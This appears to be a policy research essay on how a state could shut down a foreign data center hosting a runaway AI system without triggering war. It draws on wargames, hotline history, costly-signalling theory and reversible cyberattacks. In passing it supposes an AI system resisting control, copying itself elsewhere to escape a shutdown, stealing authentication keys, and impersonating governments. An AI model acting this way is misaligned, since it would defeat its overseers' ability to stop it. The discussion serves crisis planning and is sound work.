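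A host's cabinet would presumably contain both kinds of people. If a foreign state had just stopped the host's AI project, a minister who believed that the first AGI would determine the balance of power for the century would see an enormous loss, whatever the acting state's motive. A colleague who feared the technology might be relieved, but would have trouble saying so immediately afterward. The Two Moonshots players also had to judge whether technical claims were true, including one from an American company about its own system. A foreign rival's claims about a host's system would be harder to accept.

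In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the race to build advanced AI, teams play governments such as China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams that think they are falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI, and the game's developers say this concern has been growing. Players want to win the race, so how often they attack is weak evidence of what real governments would do. But serious players do think of attacking, and a host's advisers would too.

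### Europeans with a national champion

Three sessions in Europe come closer to a host's political position. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes these exercises, held with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to carry out many cyberattacks. A competitor then released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

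The government had publicly supported and paid FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own failure and damaging a strategic asset. The AI was not out of control and no foreign state disabled anything, but a government would face a similar problem if a foreign state shut down such a system in an emergency. Accepting the explanation would mean admitting that a company it had funded had lost control of its AI. Saying that a foreign power had attacked the country's leading technology company would be much easier, and voters would probably prefer to hear that.

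The officials also could not independently judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they had to rely on the developer's account. After a shutdown, the same developer would be the host's best source on whether the emergency was real. But it would have lost a great deal of money and would have a strong incentive to say that its system had been working normally.

Time was also short in these sessions. Officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also discussed whether to keep intelligence about the threat among trusted allies or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

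### How far to trust the exercises

After 52 runs of nine scenarios, Rich Girven of RAND wrote in October 2025 that the goal of the exercises was "not prediction but preparedness". RAND says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has now run hundreds of exercises. They take two hours and need no preparation, so busy officials can attend. They are good at showing what officials would ask for and which choices conflict. For example, the conflict between confronting China and cooperating with it is easy to miss in a written plan that deals with one culprit at a time.

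The exercises are much weaker evidence of what a government would do. The players had come to an exercise about AGI, so they had reason to suspect an AI from the start, a hint that ministers dealing with a real outage would not have. The designers also gave the players options to discuss. In the first turn, these already included military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents, so it is not surprising that players talked about both. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the four runs were not exact repeats.

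Players learned in the second turn that AI agents were responsible and could take this as a fact of the game, so they did not face the hardest question, which is whether to believe a rival government's explanation. The change in how they saw China is therefore encouraging only for cases where the host has already accepted the acting state's explanation.

Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised some of the issues, but not which groups, so readers can't tell whether people who had held high office were more cautious than junior analysts. None of the participants had anything to lose by being wrong, and none faced the pressure of a real crisis, such as angry phone calls about a hospital.

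Four runs are also too few to reliably catch a rare reaction, even one that could start a war. Suppose one cabinet in ten would order a military response on the first night. If each group behaved like an independent cabinet, there would be a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of the four groups did so. If the rate were one in a hundred, even 50 runs would miss it about 60% of the time. RAND has run some scenarios more often. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario about an AI-generated virus, but ten cabinets is still a small sample.

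### Nobody played the host

In Robot Insurgency, players first represented a government under attack and then one that wanted to attack an AI. In Cyber Surprise and Two Moonshots, they played Americans responding to Chinese progress. No published exercise appears to have put players in charge of a country whose data center another state had just disabled to stop a dangerous AI system. MIRI's two games included sabotage, but as part of a race rather than in response to an emergency.

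The rival's role is also hard to fill. On July 21, 2026, members of two House committees played Washington in an exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, Beijing was played by an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. That training included many examples of China attacking other countries' networks, but it may have taught the agent much less about how Chinese leaders would react to losing one of their own data centers.

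RAND could fill the gap without changing its format much. The players would act as ministers of a host state, and would preferably have worked in that country's government. In the first turn, a large data center would fail for no known reason. In the second, a foreign government would call to say that it had disabled the site because of a runaway AI. The designers would secretly make this claim true for half the groups and false for the rest. Every group would get the same call, but the evidence they could find by looking would depend on whether the claim was true. The designers could record whether the players put their forces on alert before or after asking to see the evidence.

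## Advance notice and hotlines, from the 1995 Norwegian rocket to the US–China AI channel

An exercise can guarantee that the acting state's call reaches the host's ministers, but real notices sometimes fail to reach the people who need them. In January 1995, Norway's notice of a research rocket reached Russia but not its radar crews, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Warnings before missile strikes in 2017, 2020 and 2025 were received, and none of the three strikes led to a wider war. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which might one day carry notice of an emergency shutdown. They have not said publicly who would answer it or whether it covers action by one side against the other's systems.

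### The rocket from Andøya

Norwegian and American scientists launched the rocket on January 25, 1995, from Andøya, off Norway's northwestern coast, to study the northern lights over Svalbard. Norway had notified about 30 countries, including Russia, of the launch weeks earlier. The notice gave a range of dates because the launch depended on the weather and the lights. Officials in Moscow did not pass the notice on to the crews who watched the early-warning radars.

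On radar, the four-stage rocket resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Even a single missile was a concern because a nuclear explosion high above Russia could blind its radars before a larger attack. Officers activated the briefcase that links the president to the commanders of Russia's nuclear forces. The forces were on high alert for about eight minutes, until it was clear that the rocket was no threat. The incident lasted 24 minutes.

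Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything. Relations with Washington were fairly good, and a single rocket was an unlikely way to start a nuclear war. But the same radar track would have been much more frightening during a military crisis, and the advance notice would have been just as useless.

After a data center fails, the officers who watch the military's networks, the night shift at the cybersecurity agency and the operator's engineers are in the same position as the radar crews. If the acting state tells only the foreign minister, these people may report an attack before the minister works out whom to call. The acting state can send all of them the same message, but only the host can decide beforehand which of them may act on a message from abroad.

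In 2000, Russia and the United States agreed to build a center in Moscow where their officers would share warning data about missile launches, but it never opened.

### The warning before Shayrat

On April 4, 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. President Trump ordered a strike on Shayrat, the air base from which the United States said the attack had been launched. Russian personnel were at the base, and American officers warned them over a telephone line that the two militaries had set up in 2015 to keep their aircraft from colliding over Syria. According to press accounts, the warning came roughly 60 to 90 minutes before the strike. Two American destroyers then fired 59 cruise missiles.

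Washington did not ask for Russia's consent, and Secretary of State Rex Tillerson said there had been no political contact with Moscow beforehand. Washington did not warn Syria, the host state, although Russia could have done so. Russia's air defenses held their fire, and no Russian deaths were reported. Moscow called the strike an act of aggression and announced it was suspending the agreement governing the telephone line. The line returned to normal use within weeks.

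The warning therefore worked, but then damaged the channel that had carried it. An acting state that had to stay in touch with the host for days would need a second channel that the host had less reason to cut, such as a neutral state's embassy.

### Iran's two warnings

On January 3, 2020, an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most prominent general, in Baghdad. Shortly after midnight on January 8, Iran told the Iraqi prime minister that its response had begun or was about to begin, and that it would hit only places in Iraq where American forces were, but did not say which ones. Ballistic missiles hit the Ain al-Asad base and an area near Erbil between 1 and 2 a.m. American commanders also had warning from their own intelligence and had moved many of their people into shelters or off the base. Nobody died, though doctors later diagnosed brain injuries in more than 100 American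 troops.

Iran's foreign minister announced that the response was over and that Iran did not seek escalation. Swiss diplomats, who represent American interests in Tehran, carried messages between the two governments. Later that day, Trump said Iran appeared to be standing down.

A few hours after the missile strike, an Iranian air defense crew near Tehran that was expecting American retaliation mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian investigators found that the crew's radar was misaligned and that its message to the command center had not gone through. Even when two governments understand each other, a few soldiers who can't reach their commanders can still cause a disaster.

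Iran gave a longer warning in June 2025. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22, and the next day Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that American forces use. Reuters reported that Iran had warned Washington through two diplomatic channels some hours ahead, and had also warned Qatar. The Americans had already moved most of their aircraft, and Qatar closed its airspace before the attack. Defenders shot down 13 of the missiles. Trump publicly thanked Iran for the early notice and announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel within hours.

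Qatar, a third-country host, was in the least comfortable position. It condemned the attack as a violation of its sovereignty, and its officials later had to deny that they had agreed to it. If a host accepts notice of a foreign shutdown and says nothing, its own citizens could likewise accuse it of having agreed.

### What made the notices work

Advance notice helps if it reaches the people who watch the alarms, and if they believe it, can check it against what happens, and have time to act.

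| | Norway, 1995 | Shayrat, 2017 | Iraq, 2020 | Qatar, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the people watching | No | Yes, from one military to the other | Through Iraq's prime minister; commanders also had their own warning | Yes |
| Believed | Never put to the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could be checked | Only by watching the rocket's path | Missiles hit the base and nothing else | Missiles hit only sites with American forces | Missiles went to one base |
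| Time to act | Weeks, all wasted | About an hour | About an hour, plus what intelligence had given | Hours |

A notice must meet all four conditions, so its overall chance of success can be low even when each condition is likely to be met. If, for illustration, it has an 80% chance of meeting each condition once it has met the earlier ones, its chance of meeting all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Sending it to two separate offices might raise the chance of meeting the first condition to 96%, if the offices fail independently, but the overall chance would rise only to 49%.

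The warnings before the three strikes were also easy to believe. Everyone knew why Trump was angry with Syria and why Iran was angry with the United States, so a warning of limited revenge was plausible. The recipients did not have to accept a technical claim about a computer system. They also wanted to avoid a larger war, and they risked little by believing the warnings, since sheltering for a night is sensible even if the warning is false.

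Checking a notice would be harder after a shutdown too. Suppose the acting state announces that it is cutting power to one hall and will touch nothing else. The host can watch whether that happens, but if the host switches off other systems as a precaution, as the authorities did in Daejeon, far more will shut down than the acting state announced. The acting state would do better to describe what it will do than to predict what the host will lose.

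### The US–China channel

The official US and Chinese texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are a few sentences long. The White House announced that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and had agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's new name for AI in general, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese State Council's version, however, says "AI" in both places. This probably makes little difference in practice, but a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident could argue that a mediocre model was not superintelligence.

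Before the summit, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that the United States had proposed alerts about AI incidents that could threaten national security. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet left "incident" undefined. The procedure was evidently unsettled too. A week after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He said his talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng had covered uncontrolled AI agents. Bessent also thought Beijing had become more worried after Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

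Bessent discussed the channel again in a speech in New York on November 10, describing it as a way to warn quickly of serious incidents (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported his description in more detail, with either government able to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models.

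That wording fits a call in which Washington admits that an American model has escaped. It does not obviously fit a call in which Washington says that a Chinese model has escaped and that the United States has just disabled the machines it was running on, because that call would be both an accusation and an admission of a deliberate act. A channel that both sides designed for the first kind of call might still work for the second, but the officials answering would have no instructions for what to do next.

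| What a caller would need to know | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which incidents call for a message | "Serious" ones, according to Bessent; the official texts give no threshold |
| Who answers, and at what hours | Nothing |
| How soon the other side must reply | Nothing |
| What the recipient should do after an alert | Nothing |
| Whether it covers action against the other side's systems | Neither official text mentions this |
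| Whether it covers third-country data centers | Neither official text mentions this |
| Whether it is working yet | Neither government appears to have said so |

The two governments may have settled some of these points in private. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack. EconoTimes, which reported his argument, also quoted Kyle Chan of Brookings, who suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

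The negotiators, Bessent and He, are both economic officials, which raises Norway's problem again. If their ministries also staff the channel, a message could reach economic staff but not the officers watching China's military networks. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, and that agreement might help more. Linking the AI channel to the military line, so that an AI alert automatically goes to a military duty officer, would cost almost nothing.

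According to both texts, another round of the dialogue would take place in November, but by early December neither government appears to have announced that it had. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen in November, and Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. If both governments keep to the agreement, a person will have to approve any military response to an outage, and a notice can at least change that person's mind.

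Neither government seems eager to turn the channel into a binding system. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. China's foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But an incident line can work without agreement on governance, and Washington and Moscow had one during the Cold War.

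### What older hotlines have done

Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried text because leaders talking through interpreters might misspeak or misunderstand each other. Its most relevant use here came on June 8, 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and an American carrier sent aircraft toward it. Soviet ships were nearby, and their crews could have taken the flight as hostile. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message on to Egypt.

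In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war that is far more specific than anything published about the US–China AI channel. Each side must immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. The side whose weapon is involved must make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Each side must also report signs of interference with its missile warning systems or related communications if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war.

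Both provisions would adapt fairly well to AI. An AI version could make the host responsible for stopping its own runaway system, so the other state could invoke that duty before acting itself. It could also require either side to send a message immediately if an outage affected military warning or command. Under such a rule, the host could ask whether the other state had caused an outage without seeming to accuse it.

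However, states do not always send the messages they have promised. On November 9, 1979, American computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. The alarm lasted minutes. The 1971 agreement was arguably meant for this sort of event, but Washington does not appear to have told Moscow, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Jimmy Carter days later, after press reports. A state that lost control of an AI system would have a strong reason to keep quiet, because the loss would be very embarrassing.

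There is little record of notices or hotlines being used for cyberattacks. In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange notices about cyber incidents through their nuclear risk reduction centers, which already handled notices of missile tests. They also set up a direct telephone line between senior officials. On October 31, 2016, the Obama administration used the link between the centers to warn Moscow about interfering in the presidential election. The link delivered the message but could not make Russia admit anything. American officials saw no attack on the vote count a week later, but nobody outside Moscow knows whether the warning contributed to that. The warning came far too late to stop the theft and publication of Democratic emails.

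### When Beijing does not answer

For an American caller, China's record is the most discouraging evidence. On May 7, 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military agency. President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's calls for a week, although the two countries had agreed on a presidential hotline the year before. Many people in China never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

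On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defense ministry later said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for talks. Regular contact between the two countries' top military officers, which China had cut back in 2022 over Taiwan, resumed only in December 2023. Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, had complained in 2021 that a hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room.

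Beijing had reasons to refuse besides resentment. Chinese officials and scholars often argue that crisis lines make the United States feel safe enough to take more risks near China. An official who answered the phone right after an American attack might also seem to accept the attack. Finally, a duty officer in Beijing is unlikely to say anything to a foreign defense department until the leadership has decided on a position, and the emergency may be over by then.

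In both the Belgrade bombing and the balloon incident, the United States had already acted, as it would have in an emergency shutdown. China can give notice of its own actions, as it did when it told Washington before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The Pentagon welcomed the notice.

If the acting state expects the host not to answer a call, it can send a written message. A government that refuses to talk can still read one, and officials in Beijing could do so without the courtesies of a conversation with an American general. The message should contain everything the host needs to respond safely without replying, because the host may not get another chance to ask questions.

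### Using a channel that nobody trusts

Even a distrusted channel is worth having, because silence would make the host more suspicious, as in the earlier worked example. A message also gives the more cautious ministers something to show the generals. Codes agreed in peacetime can show that a call comes from a government rather than the AI system, even if the two governments dislike each other.

A channel can help even when one side gives a false answer over it. On February 7, 2018, a force that included Russian mercenaries advanced on an American outpost near Khasham in eastern Syria. American officers used the same telephone line as before the Shayrat strike, and the Russian command in Syria told them that the force was not Russian. American aircraft then attacked it and killed many of the mercenaries. Whether the Russian officers were lying or did not know, their answer let both governments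 avoid treating the battle as a clash between their armies.

But governments can also use a channel to deceive each other. In the fall of 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who carried private messages to Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, passed on assurances that the Soviet Union was sending Cuba only defensive weapons, when nuclear missiles were already there. Bolshakov had apparently been misled too, which made him more convincing. The Kennedys stopped relying on him but continued to use private talks. That October, Robert Kennedy and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, secretly negotiated part of the settlement of the missile crisis. They believed each other mainly because each government could see whether the other kept its side of the deal.

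The danger for a host is that a state about to attack something else could falsely say "this is an emergency, please hold your fire". The host's generals will think of this within minutes, so the acting state should not ask the host to stand down. It can ask for something that would be safe even if the message were false, such as keeping one hall switched off and waiting an hour before retaliating, while the host keeps its forces as ready as it likes. If more sites fail during that hour without another notice, the host has lost little by waiting and has learned that the caller was lying or had lost control of the operation.

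A history of accurate messages is limited evidence that a caller is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host thinks the caller is equally likely to be honest or an opportunist building trust for one big lie. An honest caller's routine notices are always accurate, and an opportunist's are accurate 90% of the time. After ten accurate notices, the probability that the caller is honest rises from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9¹⁰), or about 74%. But a patient opportunist would make every routine notice accurate, and the probability would then stay at 50%.

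A more modest benefit of routine use is that it keeps the line working. Operators test the 1963 hotline around the clock and have sent each other passages of literature as test messages. Washington and Beijing could test the AI channel the same way, including outside working hours. If nobody answers, the two governments can fix the problem before they need the channel urgently.

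## Designing a shutdown that the host can recognize as limited

The acting state can explain itself over a tested communication line, but the host will compare that explanation with what has happened to its computers. The acting state therefore needs to disable the data center in a way that the host can recognize within hours as limited, and that a saboteur would be unlikely to choose. Research on limited war and on signals between states gives some guidance, though most of it is about troops and missiles.

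### Limits that both sides can see

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that enemies who can barely communicate can keep a war limited only if the limits differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. "No gas" worked as a limit in World War II because it was simple, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. Similarly, the United States limited its help to the French in Indochina to equipment. If it had sent troops, no particular number would have been an obvious place to stop.

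A promise to disable only 10% of a country's AI computing power would therefore be a poor limit, because the host could not measure the share lost while machines were failing. The host could tell much sooner whether the acting state had kept to one building and whether it had used explosives. Schelling added that the only limit both sides can recognize may be unfair or wasteful. Switching off one whole building might look more limited to the host than switching off a few machines in each of five buildings, even if it did more damage.

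Schelling also warned that once one side breaks a limit, the two sides may not find a new one in time. This is a problem for an acting state that promises to disable only one site, since Gruetzemacher expects the number of sites to jump abruptly if one is not enough. It would be safer to promise to avoid certain methods and types of target, such as explosives and military networks, and to keep that promise however far the AI system had spread.

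A government can propose such limits in peacetime even if its rivals refuse to discuss them. In one of Schelling's examples, an airplane passenger idly remarks to his companion that if he ever had to meet somebody on the ground below, he would head for the highest hill. If the two later have to parachute out separately, both will go there, even if the companion had thought the idea stupid. Similarly, a state could publish what it would and would not do in an emergency shutdown. Beijing might denounce the statement and still recognize the pattern if a later shutdown followed it.

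A rival also has a reason to avoid discussing limits. Schelling thought the Soviet Union might refuse to discuss them because the United States would be less willing to act if it feared that any war would be unlimited. A host that wants to deter foreign shutdowns could likewise prefer to let others believe it would treat one as war.

### Why a statement of good intent carries little weight

A saboteur can say "we mean you no harm" as easily as an honest state can. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (James Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of signal that are more believable because they are costly to the sender. Leaders can sink costs by taking an expensive step up front, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their own hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he acknowledged that real leaders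 sometimes do.

Fearon's reasoning about threats also applies to reassurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being believed is worth 50 units to the acting state, whether it is honest or a saboteur. Either would issue a press statement, which takes almost no effort. Either would also offer to pay 20 units for repairs, since it would still gain 30. But suppose that by switching off its own similar AI systems, an honest state would lose 20 units, because it considers them dangerous anyway, while a saboteur would lose 80, because it wants to win the race. Only the honest state would then switch its systems off.

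A signal distinguishes an honest state from a saboteur if the honest state would lose less by sending it than it would gain from being believed, while the saboteur would lose more than it would gain. Even a large sacrifice is weak evidence of honesty if a saboteur could bear it just as easily.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender will pay later, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are ones the sender pays now but can recover by doing what it said it would. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but when the costs were low, only reducible costs did. An acting state could deposit money with a neutral bank and get it back only if it restored the host's machines as promised.

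Verbal assurances alone may still help. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, used a model to show that "cheap talk" can change what an adversary believes, and that wars can happen because states choose not to explain their intentions. In the model, a state that feels threatened can respond by arming, finding allies or striking first. Admitting responsibility for a shutdown invites all of these responses, so the host may learn more from the admission than from the assurance of good intent that comes with it.

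### Damage that the host can undo

*Towards Reversible Cyberattacks* (Rowe, 2010) describes how an attacker could disable computers and later restore them faster than the victim could from backups. One way is to encrypt the victim's data and hand over the key afterward. For the host, repairable damage is a sign of limited aims.

But a shutdown becomes harder to reverse over time. Rowe points out that a victim may disconnect its systems, which prevents the attacker from repairing them, or load the wrong backups and make the damage permanent. A host that suspected an attack would probably disconnect its systems within hours. Some harm is irreversible from the start, such as the death of a hospital patient whose respirator stopped, or a delay to military orders.

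The host may not want the machines back either. Max Smeets acknowledged that victims could lose confidence in their systems and write them off, according to C4ISRNET's *Why reversible cyberattacks could become standard in digital warfare* (2018). A defense ministry would be especially unlikely to trust a server that a foreign state had accessed.

Smeets also saw restoration as a reward for compliance, much as criminals return data after victims pay a ransom. An acting state should make restoration depend only on a check that the AI system is gone. If it set any other condition, the host would reasonably call the shutdown blackmail.

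Rowe suggested that a neutral party such as the United Nations could hold the key and restore systems in stages. After a shutdown, it could release hospitals' data first and the AI company's last. The acting state would then have to trust the neutral party not to give way when the host demanded the rest.

Reversible damage is also weak evidence of peaceful aims. In August 2008, cyberattacks on Georgian government and news websites coincided with a Russian invasion. Rowe notes that the sites were fairly easy to repair once the attacks stopped, but this would have done little to reassure Georgians while their country was being invaded.

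### Narrow scope and the Red Cross emblem

To keep a shutdown narrow, the acting state has to know which machines to spare. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing a digital emblem that could help, a cryptographic signature showing that a computer system belongs to a hospital or aid organization that the laws of war protect. The ICRC presented a prototype in July 2026, and several national Red Cross societies have tested it, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026). Further testing will take several years, and governments would also have to write the emblem into the Geneva Conventions' protocols.

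The emblem is meant for armed conflict, but an acting state could use it in peacetime to find the hospital systems in a data center. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft of the technical requirements, notes that for some uses, checking for the emblem should be undetectable, because the owner could otherwise use it as an intrusion alarm. The acting state would also worry that a check could alert the AI system. The draft also discusses ways for the checking party to prove afterward that it had looked for the emblem, which would give the host some evidence of care.

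An emblem would only partly solve the problem, because it would identify a protected system by its internet domain name, which does not reveal which power line feeds the system or what else it needs to keep running. Someone could also put a hospital's emblem on the AI system's own servers. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), which discusses marking medical units so that autonomous weapons can recognize them, asks why anyone should trust an emblem if nobody can recognize or punish its misuse.

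### A stated time limit

A deadline for restoring the data centers gives the host's leaders a reason to wait and something to tell the public. It also constrains the acting state, because everyone will see whether the machines come back on by then. Until the deadline, however, the host cannot confirm that the promise will be kept.

The type of emergency determines how short the deadline can be. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as AI systems that interact too fast for people to follow, from an AI that resists control. He recommends circuit breakers for accidents, which interrupt a process and then reset quickly, like those stock exchanges use when prices collapse. An acting state could honestly promise to end such a shutdown within a day. It could not make that promise if the AI was resisting control, because nobody can know beforehand how long it will take to verify that the threat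 is gone.

In that case the acting state could instead limit how long it keeps control. It could promise that after 72 hours, a joint team including the host's engineers would decide which machines stayed off. Gruetzemacher also proposes restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, which would let the host recover its other services while the team worked.

### Open acknowledgment and signed messages

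In 2016 an official at US Cyber Command said the command wanted "loud" tools, which an enemy could trace with certainty to the American military. Herb Lin (2016), in *Developing "Loud" Cyber Weapons*, saw two problems with marking a tool as American. The target could scan for the marker and block anything that carried it, and a third country could copy the marker to frame the United States. Encrypting the marker and releasing the key after the attack would avoid both problems. But Lin wondered why the United States would not simply call the target's embassy and describe the attack in detail.

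In a follow-up, *Loud Cyber Weapons*, Lin distinguished tools that automatically identify their owner from attacks that the attacker can prove were its own by giving details only it could know. He asked when anyone would need the self-identifying tools. An emergency shutdown may be one such case, because governments do not always take calls, as Washington found after the Belgrade bombing. A signed notice on the disabled machines would reach the host's engineers even if their foreign minister was refusing calls.

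In *Still More on Loud Cyber Weapons*, Lin later gave a better reason for separate attack tools, which had little to do with attribution. Victims study the tools used against them and can then recognize similar ones. A state that used its spying tools for a shutdown would put its other spying operations at risk. Openly acknowledging the shutdown increases this risk, because the host's investigators then know whose methods they are studying. It also removes the protection that denial gave attackers in the survey experiments.

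A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but not that the message is true. It is mainly useful for ruling out forgeries by another country or by the AI system itself. Fainchtein and colleagues require any system for authorizing emblems to cope with stolen keys, for example by letting the authorities cancel them. A channel for AI emergencies would need the same protection, because a capable AI system might steal the key. Beijing has at least seen this technology, since the ICRC presented its emblem at China's World Internet Conference in November 2026, where it was chosen as an outstanding project, according to ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

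### Evidence, repair, and the same action at home

The most useful evidence is what the host can find for itself. Instead of sending only its own logs, the acting state could tell the host where to look in records that the acting state never touched, such as those of the electricity supplier or a telephone company. A saboteur would have a harder time forging these records, but pointing to them might still reveal how the acting state had been spying.

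An offer to restore service and pay for the damage would help a host government defend its restraint in public. Rowe adds that an attacker who has to pay for repairs has an incentive to keep the damage repairable. But payment is poor evidence of motive if delaying a rival's AI is worth far more than the bill. In December 1999 the United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the embassy it had bombed in Belgrade, but the agreement did not end Chinese doubts about the motive for the bombing.

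If the dangerous system also runs in the acting state, that state should switch it off there too, which a saboteur trying to win the AI race would be reluctant to do. If the system serves the public, foreign customers would notice the outage, so the host would not need inspectors to confirm it. Leaving the system running at home would seriously undermine the acting state's claim that it acted because the system was dangerous.

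### Third-party witnesses

A witness could watch engineers examine the disabled machines, then tell the host's public what the engineers found. The host would care a great deal about who chose the witness. In 2010 South Korea invited experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden to help investigate the sinking of its warship *Cheonan*. The investigators blamed a North Korean torpedo, but China never endorsed their finding.

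Trager's *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* offers one reason why a third country's statements can be credible even though making them requires no sacrifice. A country that promises to support a friend in a dispute may embolden that friend to take risks, so it will hesitate to promise support it does not mean. Similarly, a close ally of the host would hesitate to urge calm if it thought the host was really under attack, because it would lose a strong partner if its advice was wrong. The acting state might therefore do better to convince one of the host's friends that the shutdown is limited than to convince several of its own. Telling that friend before the shutdown would risk a leak, so the acting state might have to wait until the machines were off.

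Governments and companies have tried most of these features separately, usually for other purposes.

| Feature | Could a saboteur copy it? | Closest thing tried |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible effects | Yes, if a short delay is enough | Microsoft's eight-day suspension of Nayara's services |
| Narrow scope | Yes, if it wants to ruin only one project | Israel's strike on a single building at Al Kibar |
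| Time limit | Easy to announce, costly to keep | Iran declared its 2020 missile strike over, but only afterward |
| Open acknowledgment | Yes, but it loses the ability to deny the attack | The American strike on Shayrat |
| Signed messages | Easily | The ICRC's prototype emblem |
| Shared evidence | Harder if the host can check its own records | OpenAI's disclosures to Hugging Face and Australia |
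| Restoration and payment | Easily, if the delay is worth more than the bill | The American payment for the Belgrade embassy |
| Same action at home | Hard for a leading AI power | No known case as a signal between states |
| Witnesses | Hard if the host chooses them | The *Cheonan* investigation |

### Three ways to stop one system

Suppose that a dangerous AI system runs in a data center that also holds some of the host defense ministry's systems.

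One plan is to destroy the data center's power supply. The host's officers would probably see this as an attack on the armed forces, and perhaps as the start of a first strike. Explosions would rule out an accident, and the ministry would lose its systems whatever the motive. The plan has a good chance of stopping the machines in the building, but backup power might last long enough for the AI system to copy itself elsewhere. Repairs could take months, and the host would have trouble checking the acting state's explanation while the machines had no power.

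An unannounced software shutdown would look like a technical fault for the first few hours. Specialists would then find signs of a foreign intruder in a building that serves the defense ministry and would suspect sabotage or preparation for war, as American agencies did when they found Volt Typhoon. Meanwhile, the host's engineers, unaware of the danger, would try to restart everything. The shutdown might also accidentally disable the ministry's systems. Carvelli warns in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* that networks change constantly and that attackers can hardly foresee all the side effects.

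The acting state could instead ask the host to have the data center's operator disconnect the affected machines from the network. The operator could leave the ministry's systems running and keep the disconnected machines powered so that experts could examine them. The host would probably see this as an unwelcome request rather than an attack, because no foreigner would have touched anything. But it might refuse, or take so long to decide that the system escaped. The operator might also miss some of the affected machines, and even disconnecting all of them would not stop copies that the system had already hidden elsewhere.

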